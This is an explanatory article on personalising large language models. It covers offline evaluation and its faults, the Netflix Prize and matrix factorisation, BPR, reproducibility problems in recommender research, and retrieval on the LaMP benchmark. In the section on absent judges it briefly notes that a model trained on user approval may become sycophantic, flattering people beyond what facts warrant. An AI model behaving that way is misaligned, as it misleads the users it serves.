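# Personalising large language models to individual users: methods, evaluation and the debt to recommender systems

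## What it means to personalise a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A personalised one uses information about its users to give different people different answers to the same request. Shops and film services have tailored their offers to individual customers for decades. A personalised language model tailors the whole answer, including its content, wording and length.

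Suppose two people type the same request: write a short message inviting my neighbours to dinner on Friday, and suggest something to cook. The first is a retired chef who writes in clipped sentences. The second hardly cooks, has a daughter with coeliac disease, and ends every message with three exclamation marks. Given only this request, a model will probably write a cheerful invitation and suggest lasagne, with instructions for boiling the pasta. The chef doesn't need the instructions, and the second person's daughter can't eat the lasagne. To answer the second person well, the model needs a fact about her family, a sample of her writing, some indication of how much help she wants with a recipe, and a prediction of which dishes she would choose. None of this is in the request. She could state some of it if asked, but she may not be aware of her own writing habits.

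### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters of English, and 100 tokens at about 75 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

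The prompt is the text the model starts from. Besides the user's request, it can contain instructions from the company that runs the service and anything else the software adds. The context window limits how many tokens the model can process at once, and years of a person's email may well exceed it. An ordinary request does not change the model. When a chatbot refers to last week's conversation, it is usually because software stored some text and put it back into the prompt. Memory features in commercial products broadly work this way.

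The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the model further on a narrower body of text. Fine-tuning a whole model for every customer would be very expensive, so engineers often freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

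Preference fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers to make answers of the chosen kind more probable. One method first trains a reward model, which scores an answer by how much a person is likely to like it, and then tunes the language model towards high scores. Another, direct preference optimisation, needs no reward model. It builds the comparison between the chosen and the rejected answer into the quantity that training minimises (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). Developers normally pool many people's choices. Ziems and colleagues object that "human preferences" then covers wishes that differ and may conflict.

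An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, a person or a product. Training adjusts the numbers so that similar things get similar lists. A search that compares embeddings can therefore match the query "gluten" to a note about coeliac disease, even if they share no words. Retrieval augmentation runs this kind of search over a store of records and adds the few that best fit the request to the prompt before the model answers.

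### The general form

Write x for the request, y for the answer and u for whatever information the system has about the user. An ordinary model draws its answer from P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the request. A personalised model draws it from

P(y | x, u).

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines personalisation in nearly the same way, except that its definition takes the single most probable answer. Its u can include a profile (age, occupation, friends), past conversations with the model, things the person has written, or records such as film ratings.

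This definition is permissive. A model that opened every reply with the user's name and changed nothing else would satisfy it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, supply the missing part, a reward r(x, y, u) that measures how well answer y to request x satisfies user u. The aim is then to find, for each user, the way of answering with the highest reward on average over the requests:

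π*(u) = argmax E[ r(x, y, u) ].

Here π, the "policy", is the rule that assigns probabilities to answers for that user. Each user has their own policy in the equation, but a single model can implement all of them if the text in its prompt differs for each user.

*Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible replies to a request as a large set, the good replies as a smaller set inside it, and the replies that suit one user as a smaller set still. Two users' sets may not overlap at all, as with the chef and the coeliac's mother. The paper's formal version counts a reply as good if its probability given the request alone, P(y | x), passes a threshold. This is convenient but questionable, because a reply that suits an unusual person may get a low probability from a model that has no information about who is asking.

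Information about the user can enter at three levels, which Liu and colleagues call input, model and objective. At the input level, software adds text about the user to the prompt, such as a line about the daughter or three old invitations, and leaves the model unchanged. At the model level, further training on the user's own records changes the weights and therefore the model's probabilities, so the exclamation marks appear without anyone mentioning them. At the objective level, the user's own choices between answers replace or adjust the pooled choices, so training favours answers this person likes.

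The last two overlap, since an objective mostly takes effect by changing weights. Anyone can read a line in a prompt and correct it immediately, but it takes up space in the context window. Weights can hold habits that nobody could put into a sentence, but training them takes data and computing time, and it is hard to tell what they have absorbed. Ziems and colleagues decline to name a best technique, and say the choice depends on factors such as the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation the task needs.

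### What changes, and for whom

The dinner request involved four things to adapt. Facts about the user, such as whether the daughter has coeliac disease, are the plainest, but they go out of date. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a manager who has become a director but whose model still drafts letters with the old title. Writing style matters mainly when the model writes on the person's behalf. Preferences between answers cover length, tone and how much to explain. Xie and colleagues point out that an expert and a beginner may want different replies to the same question about a concept, and that one person may want different replies on different occasions. The choice of items, such as dishes, films or books, belongs to the much older field of recommender systems, whose classic method, collaborative filtering, predicts one person's preferences from those of people with similar records.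 For models that also act for the user, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out tasks over many steps, adds planning and the execution of actions to this list.

Preferences are the hardest of the four to define. Ziems and colleagues borrow from economics the distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. Their example is a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that follows the learner's behaviour will give those answers, while one that follows the learner's goal of learning the subject would offer hints. The reward r(x, y, u) does not determine which of these is right, so someone has to decide what it measures before training starts.

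Xie and colleagues distinguish models that predict what a user would do from models that give the user what he or she wants, and confusing the two is a related mistake. They are nearly the same for film recommendations but may differ for the invitation. A perfect prediction of the message the second person would have written includes her spelling mistakes, and she may have turned to a model to get rid of them.

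Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of personalisation: adaptation to one person, to a group with shared traits (a "persona") and to everyone. The last is ordinary preference fine-tuning, which they include for completeness but most people would not call personalisation. Fine-tuning a model for a specialised task does not by itself personalise it. Training a model to summarise contracts better improves its summaries for anybody, whereas training it on one lawyer's way of summarising is personalisation.

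Adapting to one person is the most precise option, but it needs the most data. This makes it vulnerable to the cold start, the problem of serving a user or item about which there is little or no data. Adapting to a group helps because the system can use the preferences of similar people until it has enough data about a new user. But the group may fit that user badly, and Ziems and colleagues warn that prompts built from demographic labels such as race or gender can yield stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues note that many studies exclude users with short histories. A good average in such a study describes people about whom the system already had plenty of data, and it may be a poor guide to how well the system serves new users.

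Researchers use the word "persona" for both personalisation and role-play, which causes some confusion. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, distinguish the two by whose persona it is. In role-play the model takes on a character, such as a ship's cook, whoever is asking, whereas in personalisation the persona is the user's, and the model adapts to it while speaking as itself. One system can do both. Researchers also use role-play to test personalised models, often by telling a language model to act and judge as a given person would. This simulated user stands in for the person whom the model under test is supposed to serve.

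### The absent judge

The best judge of whether an answer suits a person is that person, who is usually absent when researchers test a method. Researchers therefore use offline evaluation, which means testing on stored data without showing the output to the person concerned. This problem affects nearly all work on personalisation, and it is why researchers resort to simulated users.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 tested offline, and only two also ran studies with end users. Eighteen used invented users. Seventeen used a language model as judge, and another 14 checked whether the output matched what a real user had produced, which assumes that the model could not have done better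 than the user.

They then tried both kinds of test on their own system, which infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, proposes ways of tailoring a literature report, and writes it. In the offline test, a model acting as judge chose the tailored proposals over generic ones more than nine times in ten. In an early trial, five people liked the two kinds about equally. That trial was very small and used an earlier version of the system, but the larger study also showed a gap between the offline results and users' experience. Twenty-one computer scientists used the system in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest fell into nine common types, none of which the offline measures had caught. These included profiles that overstated what the person knew and proposals so narrow that they would have excluded useful material.

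Balepur and colleagues tested whether better-briefed judges could catch these faults. They gave four language models definitions of each fault, worked examples and the same material the users had seen, and asked the models to predict whether the user had liked each output. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two times in three. None of the four models did significantly better. The result comes from one tool and one profession, and more elaborate training might improve the judges, but much of the field relies on judges of this sort.

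An answer can look personalised when it isn't. *APM* (2026), a study of how to score style adaptation, told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. This instruction raised a judge's personalisation score by 369%.

Hiring people to judge removes some of these faults. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used models to extract stable facts and preferences from 50 users' real conversations. Hired annotators then marked which of these should affect the answer to a new request. They chose around 20% of the items, while language models chose 40 to 60%. Even when the models received only the items the annotators had approved, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than generic ones. Language models judging the same answers gave higher scores, and the best of them agreed only modestly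 with the annotators (a correlation of about 0.37).

But the annotators did not know the 50 users. They agreed only moderately with one another, as one would expect when people guess at someone else's taste, and Zhang, Liu and August say that the user should ideally be the judge. Other researchers are trying to make stand-ins for the user more faithful. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) argues that most automatic judges reproduce a pooled taste, so it gives a model one evaluator's past decisions to imitate. *PRISM-X* (2026) runs simulated users alongside the real people they represent.

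Asking users to judge answers themselves also has limits. People can say whether an answer pleases them more reliably than whether it is true or will help them next month, so a system that learns from their approval may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering them more than the facts or good advice warrant. Still, for the narrower question of whether an answer suits someone, no substitute for that person's judgement is yet trusted as much.

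This narrower question is much easier to answer with film ratings. Someone who has rated a film has already recorded how much they liked it, so a tester only has to hide the rating and compare it with the system's prediction.

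## The Netflix Prize: predicting taste from other people's ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The rules (copy at Jsoftware, 2006) also offered $50,000 a year for progress short of that goal.

Contestants received just over 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. They had to predict another 2.8 million, which Netflix had withheld from each customer's most recent ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write that earlier public data sets were orders of magnitude smaller. More than 48,000 teams downloaded the Netflix data.

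Netflix scored the entries by root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( average of (actual rating − predicted rating)² ).

Because the errors are squared, one prediction that is two stars off counts as much as four that are one star off. Netflix published each team's score on half of the hidden ratings and used the other half to decide the winner, so nobody could win by tuning a system to the public leaderboard.

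Using each film's average rating as the prediction for every customer gives an RMSE of about 1.05, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), and Cinematch scored 0.9525. In 2009 a merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, won with an RMSE of about 0.857, a 10.06% improvement on Cinematch. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 66% of predictions would be within one star of the actual rating using film averages, 71% using Cinematch and 76% using the winning system. The gain is modest for three years of work, although even a small gain in accuracy may change which films reach the top of a customer's list.

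### From neighbours to factors

The contestants relied mainly on collaborative filtering. Its older form, the neighbourhood method, looks for similar users or similar items. To predict whether someone will like *Saving Private Ryan*, a user-based system finds people who liked the same films as this person and checks how they rated it. An item-based system finds films that tend to get similar ratings from the same people, perhaps other war films, and combines this person's ratings of those. Both work poorly when people have few rated films in common, as is usually the case. Netflix's customers had rated little more than 1% of the possible combinations of customer and film.

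Matrix factorisation replaces this mostly empty table with a short vector for each user and each film, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, or factors. The user's vector is a user embedding. The predicted rating of film i by user u is

r̂(u,i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + p(u)·q(i).

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The bias b(u) is how far this user tends to rate above or below that average, and b(i) is how far the film's ratings tend to fall above or below it. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the overall average is 3.7 stars, a critical viewer named Joe rates 0.3 below average, and *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above it, so the first three terms give an estimate of 3.9. Only the last term reflects this user's taste for this kind of film. It is the dot product of the user's vector p(u) and the film's vector q(i), calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.

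Take four invented users who have rated four films, with one rating missing.

| | *Braveheart* | *Independence Day* | *Amadeus* | *The Princess Diaries* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Boris | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Derek | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? |

Nobody who rated *The Princess Diaries* liked it, so a film average would predict that Derek won't either. Now set μ at 3 and use two factors, which turn out to look like "action" and "seriousness":

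| | Bias | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| *Braveheart* | +1 | (1, 1) |
| *Independence Day* | 0 | (1, −1) |
| *Amadeus* | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| *The Princess Diaries* | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Alma | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Boris | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Carla | +0.5 | (−0.5, 1) |
| Derek | +0.5 | (−0.5, −1) |

These numbers reproduce all fifteen known ratings. Carla's rating of *Amadeus*, for example, is 3 + 0.5 + 0 + (−0.5 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 5. For Derek and *The Princess Diaries*, the average and the biases give 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The dot product adds (−0.5 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 1.5, so the prediction is 4. With two factors, 4 is the only value for the missing cell that allows an exact fit. Derek's other ratings indicate that he prefers light films without much action, and the other users' ratings indicate that *The Princess Diaries* is one.

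The model infers the factors from the ratings, and nobody names them in advance. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found that the most important factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or teenage audience at one end, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other. Many factors have no obvious meaning.

Training finds the numbers by minimising a loss, which is a sum over all the known ratings:

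Σ [ (r(u,i) − r̂(u,i))² + λ( |p(u)|² + |q(i)|² + b(u)² + b(i)² ) ].

The first part is the squared error. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large numbers, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, a model with fifty factors could fit a customer's ten ratings perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which would predict the eleventh badly. In the small example, the penalty would probably pull Derek's 4 back towards the 2.5 that the average and biases give.

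A common way to minimise the loss is stochastic gradient descent, which takes one known rating at a time, computes the error e = r(u,i) − r̂(u,i), and adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce it:

p(u) ← p(u) + γ( e q(i) − λ p(u) )

q(i) ← q(i) + γ( e p(u) − λ q(i) ),

where γ is the size of the step. Suppose that part of the way through training Derek's vector is (0.2, 0.2) and everything else has its final value. The prediction for *Independence Day* is then 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 3.5. He gave it 4, so e is 0.5. With γ and λ both at 0.1, the first number becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.248 and the second becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 0.02) = 0.148. The prediction rises to 3.6. The film's vector and the biases get similar small corrections. Derek's first number has in fact moved away from its final value of −0.5, but the next step on *Braveheart*, which the model still overrates by almost two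 stars, will push it back. Training passes through all the ratings many times until the numbers settle.

Koren and colleagues improved this basic model by letting biases and tastes change over time. They also took into account which films each customer had rated, whatever the score, since people choose what to watch. Their prize-winning entries of 2007 and 2008 combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most from variants of matrix factorisation.

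### From stars to clicks

Star ratings suited Netflix when it sent DVDs by post. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that a rating was then the main sign the company received that a customer had watched a DVD. Once Netflix streamed films, it could record what each member played, when and on what device, and which recommendations the member had ignored.

Such records are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but they are harder to interpret. People click by accident, or because something is at the top of the page. The absence of a click is even harder to interpret, because someone may have skipped a film out of dislike or may never have heard of it. If a model is trained to predict 1 for everything a person has watched and 0 for everything else, the films it ought to recommend are all among the zeros. A model flexible enough to fit this data perfectly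 would predict 0 for all of them and be unable to rank them.

Bayesian Personalised Ranking, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, set out, learns from pairs instead. It takes a film i that user u has watched and a film j that u has not, and assumes that u prefers i to j. If x(u,i) is the model's score for a film, such as the dot product p(u)·q(i), the probability of this preference is

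σ( x(u,i) − x(u,j) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for the pair is −ln σ( x(u,i) − x(u,j) ), plus a regularisation penalty as before. If the two films have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the watched film is ahead by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Writing d for the difference in scores, the step for the user's vector is

p(u) ← p(u) + γ[ (1 − σ(d)) (q(i) − q(j)) − λ p(u) ].

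Each training step moves the user's vector towards the film they watched and away from the other film, and the step gets smaller as the model gives the correct order a higher probability. There are far too many pairs to go through, so training draws them at random.

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Netflix customers and 5,000 films, with the star ratings removed. They hid one film from each customer's history and measured how often the model ranked it above films the customer had not rated. An earlier method fitted each cell of the table separately. The pairwise method did about as well with 8 factors as that method did with 128. The pairwise method also beat the best possible single ranking for all customers.

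The assumption may well be wrong for any single pair, but the method works if it is right on average. A less obvious limitation is that the method learns only an order. Anything that raises all of a user's scores equally, such as a user bias, cancels out in the subtraction, so the model can rank films for Derek without indicating whether he would enjoy any of them. Preference fine-tuning of language models also compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, though the person has normally seen both. Reward models such as PReF and LoRe combine such comparisons with a short vector for each user.

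### New users and new films

If a customer has rated nothing, training leaves their bias and vector near zero, where they started. The prediction is then roughly μ + b(i), so every new customer gets the same list of generally liked films. A new film's bias and vector also stay near zero, so its predicted rating depends only on how generously each user rates films.

The usual remedies use other information. Netflix asked new members to pick some titles they liked when they signed up. A shop can use browsing history before it has any ratings. Koren and colleagues also show how to add a learned vector for each known attribute of a user, such as an age group. For new items, a system can use descriptions. The radio service Pandora employed trained analysts to score songs on hundreds of musical characteristics, so it could recommend a song that nobody had yet played. Koren and colleagues say such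 content-based methods are generally less accurate than collaborative filtering but work better for new users and items. Many systems therefore combine the two.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that Netflix's recommendations were satisfactory for members with a long history but still not for new members, who were the most likely to cancel. Like many offline studies, the BPR experiment excluded customers with little history by keeping only customers and films with at least ten ratings each.

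### Why Netflix left most of the winning system unused

In a 2012 blog post quoted by FlowingData (2012), Netflix said that it had tested some of the new methods offline and that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into production. By then it was also concentrating on other kinds of personalisation. Netflix did adopt variants of matrix factorisation and of restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, according to Murray's (2016) notes for students at Edinburgh. It left out the large combination of models that had delivered the last few hundredths of RMSE. The contest's algorithms were still predicting star ratings on the site in 2015, although the predicted rating had become one of several pieces of information shown beside a film.

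The contest also tested less than Netflix needed, because all the hidden ratings were for films that customers had chosen to watch and rate. A system could predict these ratings well and still be poor at finding a film that someone would want to watch tonight.

Netflix based its own decisions on A/B tests, live experiments in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a system. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe tests lasting two to six months that compared how much members watched and how many kept their subscriptions. One test compared two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. The list that leaned towards popular titles performed better, although the other looked more relevant and included the original version of the series.

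Such tests are slow and need many people. If half the members in a test stay subscribed, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly two million members for each version. Netflix therefore used offline evaluation to decide which versions to test live. An algorithm ranked the catalogue without using the last two days of data, and engineers checked how high it had placed the films that members played in those two days. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt admit that the offline results did not predict A/B test results as well as they would have liked.

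One reason is exposure bias, which arises because the stored data depend on what the old system showed. Suppose a new algorithm puts *The Princess Diaries* at the top of Derek's page, but the old one never showed it to him. The log contains no play by Derek, so the offline test counts the recommendation as a failure, even if he would have watched and enjoyed the film. The more a new system differs from the old one, the less informative the test is. Training on the log also creates a feedback loop, in which films that the system recommends get more plays, and the extra plays make it recommend them more.

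Showing some items at random reduces the problem, because it produces data about choices the system would not have made. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Netflix routinely randomises parts of its homepage. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki and colleagues, 2025) used such experiments to separate the effect of matching films to people from the effect of merely displaying them. Most of the extra viewing came from the matching, and films of middling popularity gained the most. This is fairly good evidence that personalised recommendation changes what people watch, though people who watch more are not necessarily more satisfied.

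Few researchers outside large companies can run experiments like these. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* that outsiders can't repeat a company's A/B test either. Most published research therefore depends on offline comparisons, despite their faults.

### Weak baselines

An offline comparison is informative only if its baselines, the older methods being compared, are set up properly. In the 2010s they often weren't. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network recommenders presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce the results of only seven. They then compared these seven with carefully tuned simple methods, mostly of the neighbourhood type. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural recommenders. The seventh did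 better, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

On one data set of product reviews, a neural model placed the hidden item among its top five in 42% of cases. The original paper had not compared this with recommending the most popular items to everybody, which succeeded in 54% of cases.

A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), extended the sample to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Simple baselines outperformed 11 of the 12, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

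Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found the same problem in rating prediction, the task of the Netflix contest. Koren had been on the winning team and Rendle had worked on BPR, so both had a stake in the older methods. They used MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress. Earlier papers had reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for one version of matrix factorisation, among the worst scores. With a careful setup, the same method reached 0.7633, just ahead of the best new method's 0.7634. Adding ideas from the Netflix contest, such as changes over time, brought it down to 0.7485. The new methods might also have improved with more careful tuning, so the study does not show that they were worse, only that the published comparisons were no evidence that they were better.

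Tests of statistical significance did not reveal this, because they measure how much a result varies under one setup, not whether the setup is good. The contest had avoided the problem because Netflix paid for a low error however a team achieved it, whereas academics usually have nothing to publish when they get an old method to work better. Teams therefore kept improving the same plain method, and its published error fell from about 0.94 to below 0.90.

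The problem has continued despite these warnings. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined neural systems that try to infer a user's purpose and found that each performed worse than at least one traditional model. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found papers in which information from the test data had leaked into training. On one widely used book dataset, the supposed state of the art had got significantly worse over time because researchers preferred new and complex baselines to simpler, stronger ones.

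Researchers now share more code, but they often leave out the code for the baselines. Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *We share our code online*, checked 65 papers from the previous three years of a leading conference. About two thirds came with code for the new model, but only eight came with code for the baselines. None explained exactly how the baselines' settings were chosen. Without this information, readers may be able to rerun the new model, but they cannot check whether it was compared fairly.

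Recommenders built from language models, such as YouTube's PLUM, have the same problem, and it is worse because their output varies more from run to run and they have more parts to document. Shehzad and Jannach (2026), in *Reproducibility of LLM-based Recommender Systems Research*, examined 64 papers on such systems. Nearly two thirds came with source code, but none included all the details needed to reproduce its results. Of the 39 that used fine-tuning, only about 15% included everything needed to repeat the fine-tuning.

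## LaMP: retrieving from a user's past writing

The Netflix contest hid some of each customer's ratings and compared them with a system's predictions. *LaMP*, short for Language Model Personalization (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2024), does the same with papers, reviews, emails and tweets by thousands of people. Each test hides one thing that a person wrote or chose, and a language model has to reproduce it from a request and the rest of that person's history. Researchers still widely use the benchmark, which was first released in 2023.

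| Task | The model receives | Hidden answer | User history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation identification | a paper's title and two possible references | the one the author cited | the author's other papers |
| 2. Movie tagging | a film description | one of 15 tags | films the user has tagged |
| 3. Product rating | the text of a review | one to five stars | the user's other reviews |
| 4. News headline | an article | its headline | the journalist's other articles |
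| 5. Scholarly title | an abstract | the paper's title | the author's other papers |
| 6. Email subject | an email | its subject line | the sender's other emails |
| 7. Tweet paraphrasing | a tweet as reworded by ChatGPT | the original tweet | the user's other tweets |

Suppose a movie-tagging test describes a film about a police state, adapted from a novel. The tags "dystopia" and "based on a book" both fit. A user who has tagged twenty other adaptations "based on a book" will probably do so again, but the model can't infer this from the description alone. In a headline test, the model has to write the headline for an article, which in practice is a text of about 30 tokens. One of the headlines withheld from the model is "The Best Cheap Wine: Two Buck Chuck vs Three Wishes".

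LaMP splits its data in two ways. The split by user puts different people in the training and test data, to measure how well a method works for people it was not trained on. It ignores dates, so a person's history may even contain a follow-up to the article used as the test. The split by time keeps the same people in both, with their latest items as tests and their older ones as history, which is closer to a product serving an existing customer.

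Neither version tests the cold start. In the split by user, the average history ranges from 18 tweets to 287 news articles, depending on the task, and Salemi and colleagues excluded scholars with fewer than 50 papers and customers with fewer than 100 reviews.

LaMP scores citations and tags mainly by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A model can get a fair accuracy by always choosing common tags, so LaMP also uses F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a given tag, precision is the share of the model's uses that are correct, and recall is the share of the user's uses that the model finds. Averaging F1 over the tags gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. LaMP scores product ratings by mean absolute error, the average number of stars by which the prediction misses, and the four writing tasks by ROUGE, which counts the words that the output shares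 with the hidden text.

### From a history to a prompt

The models of 2023 could not take in 287 articles at once, and most of a history has little to do with any one request. Salemi and colleagues therefore put only a few records into the prompt:

prompt = C( x, R( Q(x), H, k ) ).

Q turns the request x into a search query, R ranks the records in the history H and returns the best k, and C combines them with the request. In LaMP, Q drops the instruction and keeps the article, review or email.

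R can be BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks records by the words they share with the query:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(a + 1) / ( f + a(1 − b + b·l/L) ).

The sum runs over the words t in the query. Here f is the number of times t occurs in record d, l is the record's length, and L is the average record length. The constants a and b are often 1.5 and 0.75. Each repetition of a word raises the score, but by less than the one before. Rare words get more weight through the factor idf(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) ), where N is the number of records and n is the number that contain t.

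Suppose the article on cheap wine reads: "Two supermarket red wines cost under four dollars. Which bottle should you buy?" The journalist's history contains three records, also invented.

| Past headline | Text | Words shared with the query | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Best Cheap Coffee: Store Brand vs Big Name | We tried two instant coffees blindfolded. | two | 0.98 |
| How to Keep Red Wine Fresh for a Week | A bottle of red spoils overnight. | red (twice), bottle | 2.38 |
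| Why I Gave Up on Airport Food | Nineteen dollars is too much for limp lettuce. | dollars | 0.98 |

All three records have 15 words, so length makes no difference. Each shared word occurs in only one record, which gives it an idf of 0.98. In the wine record, "red" contributes 0.98 × 5/3.5 = 1.40 and "bottle" another 0.98.

BM25 treats "wine" and "wines" as unrelated words. A dense retriever avoids this by comparing embeddings. Salemi and colleagues used one called Contriever, which scores each record by the dot product of its embedding and the query's. It would probably rank the wine record first too. They also tried recency, which selects the latest records.

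With k = 1, C places the wine record in front of the request, in the form: "How to Keep Red Wine Fresh for a Week" is the title for "A bottle of red spoils overnight." The model might then write "How to Pick a Cheap Supermarket Wine". ROUGE-1 compares this with the hidden headline:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the hidden text).

The two share "cheap" and "wine", so the score is 4/17, or 0.24. The coffee record, which BM25 ranked lower, contains the journalist's formula for comparing products. With that record in the prompt, the model might write "The Best Cheap Wine: Old Favorite vs New Rival", which scores 10/19, or 0.53. With the airport record, it might write "Why I Gave Up on Expensive Wine", which scores 0.12.

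ROUGE-L counts only the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order. If the model wrote the hidden headline with its two halves swapped, ROUGE-1 would be a perfect 1 and ROUGE-L would be 0.6.

Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, FlanT5-base, on each of the seven tasks. Retrieval improved its scores on all of them, by 23.5% on average. A larger model without fine-tuning gained 12.2% on average, although its score on the tweet task fell slightly. In the split by user, retrieval raised the small model's citation accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 73%, and its ROUGE-1 for headlines from 0.153 to 0.186.

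On the email task, much of the improvement from retrieval had little to do with the sender's habits. ROUGE-1 was 0.379 without retrieval. Adding a random email by anyone raised it to 0.473, presumably because it gave the model an example of a subject line from this collection. A random email by the same sender gave only slightly more, 0.486, while the sender's best match by BM25 gave 0.586. Some of that last increase may come from emails in the same conversation, which tend to share a subject line.

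### Training the retriever on the answer

Nobody has labelled which of a journalist's old headlines would help with a new one. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) obtained such labels from the language model's output. For each request, they took 16 candidate records, put each in a separate prompt, and scored the model's output against the hidden text. In the wine example, the coffee record scores 0.53, the wine record 0.24 and the airport record 0.12.

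One version of their method turns each record's score s(d) into a target probability:

p(d) = exp( s(d) ) / Σ exp( s(d′) ).

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the three records get probabilities of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. Training then adjusts the dense retriever until its own scores, converted in the same way, give similar probabilities. The other version uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more probable. The reward is the gain over the record that the untrained retriever ranks first. If that is the wine record, the reward is 0.53 − 0.24 = 0.29 for choosing the coffee record and −0.12 for choosing the airport record.

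This approach borrows from recommenders that learn to rank from clicks and purchases instead of expert labels. A click is evidence about one item, but here the only evidence is the quality of the text the model writes after reading the record.

The trained retrievers alone brought modest gains. Citation accuracy rose from 63.6% with the untrained Contriever to 66.8% with the better trained version, but neither version improved tweets over using no history. The paper's best result, an average gain of 15.3% over no personalisation, came from generating six outputs for each input and using another trained model to choose among them. Five outputs each used a different way of ranking records, and the sixth used no history. This takes much more computing than generating one output, but it helped because no option was best in every case. Leaving out the history was best in between 8.5% and 18.4%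 of comparisons, depending on the task.

### Relevance and usefulness

The coffee record was less relevant than the wine record but more useful. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, argue that relevance is generally a poor proxy for usefulness. In their example, a user asks for relaxing films for Friday night. One old record mentions Friday night but is about suspense. Another, about unwinding after work, shares fewer words with the request but helps more. Useful records can also interfere with each other. A record that mentions young children may help by itself but narrow the request too much when combined with the one about unwinding.

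Their system, PURPLE, therefore learns to choose lists of records. Contriever supplies 20 candidates and PURPLE selects five in order, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 lists. A small neural network gives each candidate a score f between 0 and 1, taking into account the request and the other candidates. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard formula for rankings, converts these scores into the probability of a list:

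P(p₁, …, p_K) = Π f(p_k) / ( S − f(p₁) − … − f(p_(k−1)) ).

Here S is the sum of all the scores, and the product runs over the positions k from 1 to K. This is equivalent to drawing records one at a time without replacement, each with a probability proportional to its score. If the coffee, wine and airport records score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of drawing coffee and then wine is 0.6/1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45.

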